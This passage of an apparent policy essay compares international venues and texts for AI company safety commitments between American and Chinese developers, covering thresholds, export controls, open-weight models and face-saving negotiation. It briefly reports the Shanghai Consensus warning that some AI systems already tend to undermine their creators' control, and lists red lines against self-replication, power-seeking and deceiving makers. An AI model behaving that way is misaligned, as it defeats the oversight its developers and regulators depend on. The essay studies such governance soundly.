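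If an AI version of the Compact worked the same way, a developer that reported every year that it had not tested for biological risk would keep its place, while one that tested thoroughly but never filed a report would lose it. This is a serious weakness, but the rule would still be stricter than anything attached to the Seoul commitments. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were still on the Seoul list when METR found that they had published no safety framework. Under the Compact's rule, they would have had to publish something or leave, and even a poor document would have given critics something to examine.

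None of the Compact's existing principles specifically addresses dangerous AI. The Compact added its tenth principle, on corruption, in 2004, a year after governments adopted a UN convention against corruption. The other nine principles are also based on texts that governments had agreed. An eleventh principle on AI would probably need a similar basis, which does not exist.

It would probably also be vague, because it would have to suit cement companies as well as AI developers. Under the seventh principle, businesses should support "a precautionary approach to environmental challenges", and the same wording applied to AI would be about as demanding as WAIC's request for prudence.

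Hundreds of Chinese companies and many American ones have joined the Compact, which shows that *P* in the earlier inequality, the political burden of signing, can be low at the UN for companies from both countries. But *D*, the burden of the duties, is also low, so their signatures do not show that they would promise at the UN to withhold a model.

### Paris and New Delhi

The AI summits after Seoul moved further from company safety commitments. France hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The summit counts as Western-led on a strict reading, because France is an American ally, yet China signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI while the United States and Britain refused. About 60 countries and international bodies signed, including India. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately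 address national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech.

Paris therefore reversed the pattern one would expect from Seoul. China signed a statement at a Western-hosted summit, while Britain, which had helped write the Seoul commitments, did not. The obvious explanation is the content of the Paris statement, which emphasized access and sustainability and imposed no duties on developers. For governments, at least, what a text says can matter more than who hosts the meeting.

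The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the next summit, which India held in New Delhi in February 2026. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* counts 91 endorsing countries and international organisations and describes the declaration as voluntary and non-binding. The United States signed even though Kratsios had come to New Delhi to reject global governance of AI. It is therefore willing to sign some multilateral texts that require little of their signatories.

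The New Delhi summit also produced a document for companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which contains two promises. Companies agreed to publish anonymized, aggregated information about how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India's technology ministry said the usage data should inform policy on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

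Neither commitment deals with severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control, but that these subjects "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. The commitments were familiar to some signatories, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies of how people use their models.

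telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine signatories. Five are American (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta) and four are Indian (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI). None is Chinese.

This bears on the comparison between Seoul and the Chinese commitments, which lacked any case of a foreign host offering a text without thresholds. New Delhi comes close to being one. If none of the nine leading Chinese developers signed, the share for a foreign host and an undemanding text is 0/9. Putting that figure in place of the missing one gives

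7/9 − 1/9 = (7/9 − 0/9) + (0/9 − 1/9)

The effect of moving from a foreign host to a Chinese one would then be slightly larger than the whole gap, and the effect of the content would be slightly negative.

I would be wrong to lean on this result if it were the only evidence, and so would anybody else.

The organisers may not have invited any Chinese company. China is also far from seeing India as neutral, because the two countries have a long-running border dispute and India joined the US-led Pax Silica coalition on the sidelines of the summit. A Chinese company might also object to publishing usage data for reasons unrelated to safety. The result slightly strengthens the case that the host matters, and it shows that a host outside the West does not automatically attract Chinese developers.

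*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.) traces how the summits' discussion of safety moved from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. Switzerland, the next host, belongs to neither NATO nor the European Union, which makes it a more plausible neutral host than Britain, France or India. If companies were asked to sign a text covering severe risks there, the summit would be a better test of a neutral venue than New Delhi was, especially if the organisers published the list of companies they had invited.

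### Singapore's scientific meetings

Singapore has used its good relations with the US and Chinese governments to bring researchers together. In April 2025 it hosted about 100 of them for a conference on AI safety. Participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The resulting Singapore Consensus sorts research priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. It also identifies areas where rivals have reason to share their work, since an accident at one company can hurt the others.

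The document imposes no duties. Its value for company commitments is indirect. Two developers cannot meaningfully promise to stop at the same level of risk until they agree on how to measure it. But the American participants included employees of leading developers, while the best-known Chinese participants came from universities, so a Singaporean pledge would first need Alibaba or DeepSeek to take part.

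### APEC under a Chinese chair

China chaired the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in 2026. APEC works by consensus and the United States is one of its 21 members, so its joint texts need both governments' consent. The leaders met in Shenzhen in November, where Xi Jinping also held talks with Donald Trump, according to the Chinese news portal China.com.cn.

Safety was a small part of the agenda. In July the Cyberspace Administration of China hosted a forum on AI in Chengdu. APEC (2026) announced a statement there that encourages cooperation on secure development and deployment, responsible adoption, a good environment for innovation, and broad participation. APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) reports that participants thought the next challenge was to turn the technology into practical benefits, rather than to develop more powerful models. People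 who hold that view have little reason to spend time on thresholds for more powerful models.

In Shenzhen, APEC leaders adopted a separate statement on emerging technologies and jobs, published in full in Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026). The statement promises training for workers, help for small businesses and stronger protection of labour rights, but places no safety duties on AI developers. APEC officials will report on progress each year. In their main text, the *Shenzhen Outlook*, the leaders reaffirmed that APEC is "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building" (APEC, 2026).

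The most interesting precedent is the "Shenzhen initiative" on open trade, innovation and connectivity, released by the APEC CEO Summit, a business meeting that runs alongside the leaders' meeting. It was the first outcome document of its kind in the summit's 30 years, according to Xinhua's *APEC CEO Summit 2026 releases Shenzhen initiative* (2026). It shows that a business meeting in China, attached to a forum that includes the United States, can issue a shared text. But the initiative was issued on behalf of "the Asia-Pacific business community", so it binds no particular company. A similar text on AI safety would need to name the companies making the commitments.

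Vietnam chairs APEC in 2027. It has signed the agreement to found WAICO and has close economic ties with the United States, so China and the United States might both accept it as the host of talks on such a text. Nobody is known to have proposed this.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the clearest case of a jointly convened forum, because both Chinese and Western scientists lead them. Their texts are also the most demanding of any venue in this comparison. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists signatories from earlier meetings, including Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto.

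The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, just before WAIC. Concordia AI notes a change of tone in the meeting's statement, the Shanghai Consensus. Earlier statements had treated the risks as mostly in the future, whereas this one warned that some current systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. It called for safety assurance from developers, verifiable red lines and investment in systems that are safe by design.

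According to the version of an earlier IDAIS statement in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, safety assurance would require developers to demonstrate to their domestic authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross red lines. The red lines from the 2024 Beijing meeting cover AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers.

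A company that signed the Seoul commitments decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the IDAIS proposal, a company would have to persuade a regulator in its home country, so DeepSeek would not have to open its models to Americans, or OpenAI to Chinese officials. The statement also envisages an international body that could set standards for these domestic regulatory systems and verify them, with market access as one possible incentive.

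Individuals sign IDAIS statements, so no company has accepted these duties by signing one. StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo and the xAI adviser Dan Hendrycks signed in Shanghai. The *Individual Signatories* list for a similar text, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, includes Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu (now called Z.ai abroad).

A personal signature avoids most of the downsides in the inequality. It doesn't oblige the company to do anything, so *D* is close to zero, and the company can disown it if a ministry objects. Founders can therefore endorse much more than their companies do. StepFun's co-founder endorsed red lines with foreign scientists, while the company did not sign even the mild Chinese commitments. Still, the signatures show that founders of Chinese developers can publicly support red lines alongside foreigners. An obvious next step would be for IDAIS to ask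 Zhu and Tang what their companies would need to sign a version.

### Broad membership or specific duties

| Venue or text | Membership | Access for firms | Strength of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None as companies | Evidence only, no prescriptions |
| UN Global Dialogue | 163 countries in 2026 | Can take part and donate | Co-chairs' summary |
| UN Global Compact | Around 20,000 companies | Can sign | General principles, compulsory annual report |
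| Paris statement | About 60 signatories, with China but not the US | Cannot sign | Non-binding, no duties for developers |
| New Delhi Declaration | 91 signatories, with both China and the US | Cannot sign | Voluntary and non-binding |
| New Delhi company commitments | American and Indian firms among those named | Can sign | Two specific promises, neither on severe risks |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers from several countries | Staff can take part | Research priorities |
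| APEC texts, 2026 | 21 economies | Can attend; business summit issues its own text | Non-binding, no duties for developers |
| IDAIS statements | Scientists and other experts | Individuals can sign | Specific demands that bind nobody |

The texts that the most governments support contain the fewest duties for developers, partly because each additional member is another that might reject a clause. If every member must accept a clause, and each of *n* members independently does so with probability *a*, the clause survives with probability *aⁿ*. When *a* is 0.95, that probability is 90% with two members, 34% with APEC's 21 and about 0.02% with the 163 countries that went to Geneva.

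Countries do not really decide independently. If the 163 followed the lead of five blocs, the chance would rise to 77%, and agreement between the United States and China would matter more than the number of delegations. Experts at Brookings similarly doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the two countries first cooperated on particular issues, such as incidents involving open-weight models.

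Voluntary lists avoid this problem. The hosts in Seoul settled on a text and only the companies that accepted it signed, so Tencent's absence did not weaken the halting clause for OpenAI. A list open to every company in the world can still impose specific duties, though fewer companies will sign it. But as New Delhi showed, hosts may choose easy duties even when nobody has a veto, perhaps because they want famous companies on stage.

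Specific duties are also the ones companies most want to escape later. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds. Companies rarely need to weaken a vague promise, so leaving one unchanged is not evidence that it is strong.

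One of the Brookings participants compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra's conductor, coordinating existing institutions rather than creating new frameworks. For company commitments, this could mean a public register. Companies would sign specific texts wherever they found it easiest, and a UN office would record each promise and publish the names of companies that failed to report. The Global Compact does similar clerical work for far more companies than build frontier models. A register would also make the texts easy to compare, and it would show that companies that had signed only the Chinese commitments had not promised to halt a dangerous model. That might make the UN less appealing to Beijing as a main channel.

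## Equal obligations for American and Chinese firms

If a UN register listed the Seoul and Chinese commitments side by side, someone in Beijing would soon question whether the comparison was fair. DeepSeek and OpenAI have different amounts of computing power, release their models in different ways and answer to governments that treat each other's companies as security risks. Even if both companies signed the same text in a venue they liked, they could take on very different obligations.

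### What "symmetric" can mean

People who call for symmetric obligations may want any of four things:

- identical wording, so that every signatory accepts the same sentences
- equal practical burden, so that keeping the promise costs each firm a similar share of its money, computing power or sales
- equal inspection, so that outsiders with similar access and independence check every firm
- simultaneous entry into force, so that the duty starts for everybody on the same day

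Obligations can be equal in their wording, in the burden they impose, or in how much they let outsiders learn about each company's models, but these kinds of equality conflict. For example, a hypothetical safety test needs 2,000 chip-days (the work of 2,000 chips for one day). The test would use 2% of a month's computing at a company with 100,000 chip-days a month, and 10% at a company with 20,000. To equalize the burden, the agreement would have to let the smaller company run only a fifth of the test. The two companies' obligations would then be worded differently, and outsiders would know less about the smaller company's models.

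Equal inspection can also burden firms unequally, because an auditor who spends a week inside each company sees more valuable secrets at the one with the better model. On ChinaTalk, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment raises the related concern that learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability may indirectly help a developer build it.

### A freeze or a threshold

The conflict is sharpest for promises to stop. If the best American model scores 100 on some measure of capability, the best Chinese model scores 85, and both improve by five points a month, the Chinese developer is three months behind. That is close to the lag Raschka measured for open-weight models in December 2026. The table shows what the two models would score after six months under different rules.

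| Rule | American model | Chinese model | Months stopped (US / China) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 130 | 115 | 0 / 0 | 15 points, or 3 months |
| Joint freeze | 100 | 85 | 6 / 6 | 15 points, or 3 months |
| Common threshold at 100 | 100 | 100 | 6 / 3 | None |
| Both at half speed | 115 | 100 | 0 / 0 | 15 points, or 6 months |

All three restrictions have the same wording and start date for both developers. But the freeze keeps the Chinese developer in second place for as long as it lasts, while the threshold stops only the American developer until the Chinese one catches up.

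Setting the threshold higher does not help the leader. If the leader starts at *a*, the follower at *b*, and both gain *r* points a month, they reach a threshold *T* after (*T* − *a*)/*r* and (*T* − *b*)/*r* months. The leader therefore waits (*a* − *b*)/*r* months for the follower, which is three months here for any *T* above 100. If the leader improves faster than the follower, a higher threshold makes the wait longer.

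A threshold is still easier to justify on safety grounds than a freeze. A model that scores 85 may pose none of the danger that justifies stopping at 100, so a freeze could hold back a developer whose model is harmless. The Seoul threshold is also less strict than the one in the table, because a signatory may exceed it if safeguards bring the remaining risk back down. A leading developer that builds good safeguards therefore does not have to wait for other developers.

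President Trump's objections to working with China on AI fit this example. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him on 26 September: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he argued that governing AI together with Xi Jinping would hurt American companies, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports. That fear is reasonable for a common threshold, because the leader would lose its lead. It is a weaker objection to a joint freeze that both sides could verify, which would preserve the lead. But Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes" of any kind, and in Shenzhen in November he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

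### Restrictions on Chinese firms

A Chinese company might resent even a perfectly balanced text because the US government has restricted the chips, computing power and models that Chinese developers can obtain. American developers have added limits of their own.

| Date | Measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2022 | The US government restricts exports of advanced chips to China | Limit Chinese military uses and the training of the most advanced models |
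| July 2024 | OpenAI blocks access to its programming interface from China | China is not among the countries it supports |
| January 2025 | The US Commerce Department puts Zhipu on its Entity List | AI research that supports China's military modernization |
| March 2025 | The department adds the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Support for China's military modernization |
| September 2025 | Anthropic bars companies that are more than half Chinese-owned | Beijing could compel them to share data or help its military |
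| June 2026 | The US government restricts foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models | National security |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department requires licences for chip exports to five more countries and for large-scale remote computing by Chinese companies | Risk of diversion to China |

The Entity List bars organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with a listed body or transferring technology to it without a licence. The US government added Zhipu to the list about eight months after the company signed safety commitments in Seoul. Nothing suggests that signing caused the listing, and the government's stated reason was unrelated to those commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud both deny American allegations of military ties.

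The Beijing academy, a research institute, had signed neither set of company commitments, but it helped found CnAISDA and its scientists have joined the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The two listings suggest that taking part in safety work does not protect an organisation from American sanctions. For a Chinese company, that lowers the expected benefit of signing a Western text, *B* in the earlier inequality. MiniMax and 01.AI still joined the Seoul signatories within weeks of Zhipu's listing, so the effect was not decisive.

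A more practical obstacle, according to AI Frontiers, is that a place on the Entity List is bound to discourage even the non-commercial contact that the list allows, because the boundaries are unclear on a subject as technical as AI. If a commitment required signatories to share red-teaming methods, for example, OpenAI and Google could routinely exchange them. Sending one to Zhipu would be legally risky, and an American company would have to ask its lawyers whether doing so counted as transferring technology.

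The military grounds for these listings also look different from Beijing's perspective. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026 and now seek defence partnerships. The US government would presumably reply that its controls exist to slow China's military. That policy is coherent, but it isn't designed to treat the two countries' firms alike.

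Access to models became a separate grievance in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in widely used software, and it gave selected organisations access to repair their systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that this programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The US government's June order restricted all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, though the government later lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic had good reason to be selective, because a model that can find flaws can also exploit them. But a Chinese bank running the same software as an American one had the same flaws and could not use Mythos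 to find them.

The US Commerce Department issued the latest restriction, a rule on chips and remote computing, at an awkward moment, on 16 November 2026, a day before Trump was due in Shenzhen. Six days earlier, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called for a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity" and expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). According to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), the US government wanted to close a loophole that let Chinese companies use advanced chips in other countries' data centres.

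China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion that ran counter to "the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Days earlier, the ministry had complained of "discriminatory lists of various kinds" (Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026)). Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry had also opposed such sanctions in October. These complaints are about trade, and neither foreign ministry spokesperson threatened to keep Chinese companies out of safety commitments, so the link between the complaints and the missing Seoul signatures is an inference.

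Beijing also restricts technology. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the proposal came while the two governments were making progress in their AI safety dialogue. An American official could therefore make much the same complaint about timing.

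### Why Beijing agreed to talk

Export controls hurt the first American attempts to discuss AI safety with China. Julian Gewirtz, a former Biden official who was senior director for China on the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing was unreceptive at first. He recalls that Chinese officials disliked the controls and also saw the proposal for talks as part of an increasingly heated competition over AI.

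According to Gewirtz, Beijing changed its approach because it realized that other countries were looking to the two most powerful ones for leadership on AI, and because it saw little downside in taking part. He does not mention any concession on chips or say whether the Americans persuaded their counterparts or wore them down. He is also describing Chinese motives from the American side.

If he is right, the grievance delayed talks without preventing them. That is weaker evidence about commitments, because leaders risk little by talking when the talks oblige nobody to do anything. The United States then became the sceptical side, with the Trump administration at first mocking AI safety. Gewirtz credits Mythos with changing the administration's mind, and Sheehan's impression in May 2026 was that Washington was again the side pushing to discuss the subject.

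### The retreat from American pause pledges

A Chinese developer looking at the American signatories in 2026 would have seen them backing away from the hardest promise in the Seoul text. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July, Anthropic and three of its rivals had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of them had made a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and its reviewers mostly share its worries, but its recommendations are specific. For instance, it asks Anthropic to reverse the change to its pause commitments in the third version of its safety policy.

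The Seoul clause on halting makes no exception for a company whose competitors keep going. A Chinese company that signed it today would agree to the same text as Anthropic, but if it took that text literally, it would be promising more than Anthropic now promises in its own policy. The five leading Chinese developers that never signed could reasonably ask why they should sign now. The American companies could answer that they retreated partly because rivals, including those five, had made no such promise.

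Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute found every such call "heavily conditioned". Companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop simultaneously under the same verifiable terms, and no company had committed to move first.

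These conditions require identical wording, equal inspection and simultaneous entry into force, but not an equal burden. The joint freeze in the earlier example meets them, even though it holds the American model at 100 and the Chinese one at 85. A Chinese developer therefore has an obvious reason to prefer a threshold. The proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

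Conditional promises also have a logical weakness. Suppose OpenAI promises to stop only when DeepSeek stops, and DeepSeek promises to stop only when OpenAI does. Both companies keep their promises if both stop, but also if neither ever does. Getting both to stop requires something outside the two promises, such as an agreed date or a test result that both accept.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 American companies accepted new duties that no Chinese company shares. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document with Trump on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) It describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

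- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. But the companies are to hire their outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

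Chinese firms could probably accept much of this. The Chinese commitments already cover internal safety teams and testing before release. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are listed and have independent directors, though DeepSeek is private. The four layers contain no promise to withhold a model, so a company would pay mainly for staff and auditors and run little risk of losing a finished product. In the earlier inequality, *qL* would be close to zero.

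Outside audits would be the hard part. CAICT already assesses models, but it also collects the companies' pledges and answers to a ministry that wants the industry to grow. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for severe risks, but it also develops models. An American auditor at Zhipu would face the same legal uncertainty as an American developer that wanted to share a test. The American arrangement is not obviously more independent, since each company hires its own auditor. For inspection to be equal, both sides would have to agree on what makes an auditor independent, which may be harder than agreeing on the duty.

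Chinese companies might also argue that they already undergo outside inspection. On ChinaTalk, Sheehan describes a "funny inverse" in which Chinese developers face heavy state requirements and so do little voluntary testing for frontier risks, while American developers have faced few requirements and focused on voluntary tests. Adding the same audit to both would leave the Chinese company with the larger total burden. But Chinese regulators test mainly for content, and a model that passes may still help somebody attack a power grid. A fair text could give credit only for state tests that cover the same risks as the audit.

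The accord does not depend on Chinese participation. The six companies signed on the day Trump rejected working with Xi on AI and did not wait for Alibaba. If AIIA added an audit clause in 2027, the American companies would have been bound alone for some months, paying some auditors' fees. Simultaneous entry into force matters a great deal for a promise to stop, but hardly at all for inexpensive duties like this one.

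### Open-weight models

The same risk limit can be easy to meet for a company that keeps its model's weights private and nearly impossible for one that publishes them. For example, a rule might cap the risk remaining after safeguards at 2 on an invented scale. Two companies have equally capable models, each with a risk of 10 before safeguards. One serves its model from its own computers, where filters and account checks remove 90% of the risk, so the model scores 1 and the company may release it. The other plans to publish its weights. Anybody who downloads them can remove the safeguards, so its model still scores close to 10.

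Keeping its models closed gives Anthropic more control over their use. The company withheld Mythos from the public but released Fable 5 with safeguards against sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. An open-weight developer has no dependable way to restrict a released model like this. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, accept a weaker model, or keep the weights private, which would mean giving up its business model.

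This mostly burdens Chinese firms because, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, almost all Chinese models are open. They expect Beijing to see American pressure over open models as a backdoor way to restrain China's competitiveness. They also note that the Trump administration encourages open models at home, so such pressure would contradict Washington's policy.

The asymmetry comes from how a model is released, though, not from the developer's nationality. The French developer Mistral made a similar complaint about the Future of Life Institute's index, telling Axios that it penalizes open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. An American company that published its models' weights would face the same difficulty as Moonshot.

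A rule can be fair even if it burdens some firms more than others. If publishing a model's weights is more dangerous than offering a filtered service, a rule about danger should restrict publication more. Beijing's proposal on exports makes a similar distinction. AsiaOne reports that it covers the deployment of models abroad when they contain restricted technology but exempts access through an API.

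A text could reduce the problem by counting only the risk that a release adds to what is already available. DeepSeek's risk policy does something similar when it ranks a new model partly against the best open-weight model available. Publishing a model weaker than one anybody can already download probably adds little danger. But every release by a leading developer would then raise the level that all the others could match without restriction, and several small increases in risk could add up to a large one that no company was responsible for.

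Chinese models with published weights are easier for outsiders to inspect than closed American ones. American researchers can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it without asking Moonshot, but nobody in China can do the same with Mythos. An equal right to test released models would therefore demand more of American companies, while an equal limit on releases would demand more of Chinese ones. Accepting both rules could be the basis for a bargain, but Chinese developers would also have to allow some inspection inside their companies, because published weights do not reveal what a company is still training or how it monitors its models.

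### Whether to keep export controls out of safety talks

So far Washington has kept chip controls off the agenda. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said they were not discussed at the May 2026 summit, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. In September he said the talks in New York had excluded them too, although they are the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

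MacCarthy and Schonander defend the separation. They want the talks to be a regular exchange of technical methods in which neither side trades concessions. If Washington offered chips in return for limits on Chinese models, every useful testing method would become something to trade. They cite a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, where the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. A narrow agenda can also win over people who want tighter controls. One of them, the former Biden official Chris McGuire, agrees that such controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander apply the rule to Washington too, and say it should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese capabilities.

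In Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, each side adopts a safety measure because it finds the measure sensible, not because the other side has promised to do the same. This avoids most arguments about symmetry, since nobody has to prove that two burdens are equal. For example, American firms signed the White House accord without a Chinese counterpart.

The first argument against separating chips from the safety agenda is that chips determine how much a safety test costs a company, so an agenda without them cannot make that cost equal for American and Chinese firms. The November rule may have raised it for Chinese developers that rent computing power abroad. The separation is also less complete than it sounds. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, in a round that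 also dealt with tariffs. From Beijing's perspective, the talks included trade and left out only its main complaint about AI.

However, Beijing is partly responsible for the chip shortage. Trump signalled in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, but reportedly none had arrived by May 2026, which CSIS attributes to Chinese restrictions on purchases. Looser American export controls might therefore help Chinese developers less than they hope.

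Keeping safety commitments separate from the chip issue seems right for exchanging test methods and reporting incidents, which take little effort and help both sides whatever happens to chips. Separation is much less convincing for a promise to withhold a model. Leading American developers have already declined to make a promise of this kind that would hold regardless of what their rivals do, and Chinese developers, with fewer chips and more open models, have no reason to promise more.

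The Commerce Department might ease the problem without undermining the purpose of the controls by licensing remote computing that Chinese companies use only for safety tests. Because the same chips can also train models, the data centre would have to run the tests itself and record the hours. The developer would then have to trust the data centre with an unreleased model. Alibaba might well refuse to give its weights to an American data centre, but it might accept one in Singapore.

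## Wording and procedures that save face

A data centre in Singapore could run the same tests on the same chips as one in Virginia, but Alibaba might still prefer Singapore for two reasons. American officials would find it harder to reach the weights there, and Alibaba's executives could defend the choice more easily in Beijing. The second reason is about face, and changing the wording or procedure can sometimes address it without weakening the test.

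### What face means in a negotiation

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *On Face-Work* (1955), defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter with others. Thomas Schelling applied the idea to governments in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he called it "a country's reputation for action". He argued that a government that backs down on one matter leads others to expect it to back down on the next.

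In *On the Concept of Face* (1976), the psychologist David Ho traced the word to China but argued that people in every society care about face, though societies differ in what earns or loses it. Some of the best experimental evidence comes from American teenagers. In *The Effects of Need to Maintain Face on Interpersonal Bargaining* (1968), Bert Brown had boys play a bargaining game against an opponent who exploited them. Some then heard that an audience of their peers thought they had looked foolish, and others that they had looked good. The humiliated boys retaliated more harshly, even though this reduced their own winnings.

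Face therefore depends on an audience. Tencent's audience includes its ministry, and OpenAI's includes Congress. In the earlier inequality, *B* > *D* + *P*, a loss of face is part of *P*, the political harm from signing. A good face-saving device lowers *P* and leaves *D*, the burden of carrying out the duties, unchanged. If the device also lowers *D*, the parties have weakened the duty, and they may not admit it.

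### Seven techniques and the concession each one hides

A government can hide the foreign origin of an idea by publishing a domestic text first. If it later signs an international version, it can tell its own officials that other countries have accepted its view. The danger is that the domestic text becomes a substitute for the international one.

Matched texts, one issued by each host, let one side accept duties that the other drafted without being seen to do so. Because each company signs at home, two such texts could collect more signatures than either host could alone. But somebody has to compare the texts clause by clause, and both hosts have reasons to call them equivalent when they are not.

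Mutual recognition of tests, which China's Action Plan proposed in 2025, lets a domestic inspection take the place of a foreign one. It requires each country to have an examiner with both skill and authority, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither country has one. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from the leading laboratories, but only by voluntary agreement, and it cannot stop a release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. In China several ministries share responsibility for AI, and none has a clear mandate to judge frontier risks.

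A simultaneous announcement hides from outsiders which side agreed first. It suits obligations that both sides fear taking on alone, although the slower side can delay everyone.

Parties that set their own targets can keep the bargaining out of view. In November 2009, a day after the White House announced an American target for the Copenhagen climate conference, China's State Council announced that China would cut carbon emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% from their 2005 level by 2020. China presented this as its own decision and reported reaching the target about three years early. The early result could mean that the policy worked well or that the target was easy. The Seoul thresholds, which each company sets for itself, also risk being too lenient.

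A neutral chair can propose a compromise without revealing who wrote it, so a negotiator who would lose face by accepting a rival's draft can accept the chair's. Dean Pruitt and Douglas Johnson tested this in *Mediation as an Aid to Face Saving in Negotiation* (1970). Bargainers made larger concessions when a mediator suggested them, and felt less weak for making them. The mediator's suggestion did not change what the concession was worth, so this technique comes about as close as any to lowering *P* alone.

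Confidential reporting lets the people who need to act on a failure learn about it without making it public. Since 1976, American pilots have reported their own mistakes to an office at NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If AI companies used a similar system, however, outsiders who heard of few accidents in a year could not tell whether few had happened or few had been reported.

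### China's initiative before Bletchley

The best-known example of a domestic text that came first is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in Beijing on 18 October 2023. It calls for developers to keep AI under human control and for testing based on levels of risk. It also opposes exclusive blocs and supports a new institution under the UN. On 1 November a Chinese vice-minister attended the British-hosted summit at Bletchley Park, where China signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

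Singer attributes the order of events to the need for legitimacy at home, where an idea lasts longer if officials can trace it to distinctively Chinese roots. He adds that Beijing regards the two documents as complementary and often praises Bletchley. Beijing made a concession by joining a text about "frontier AI", a Western framing, at a summit where Britain controlled the guest list. The declaration made this easier by accepting that approaches may differ with national circumstances.

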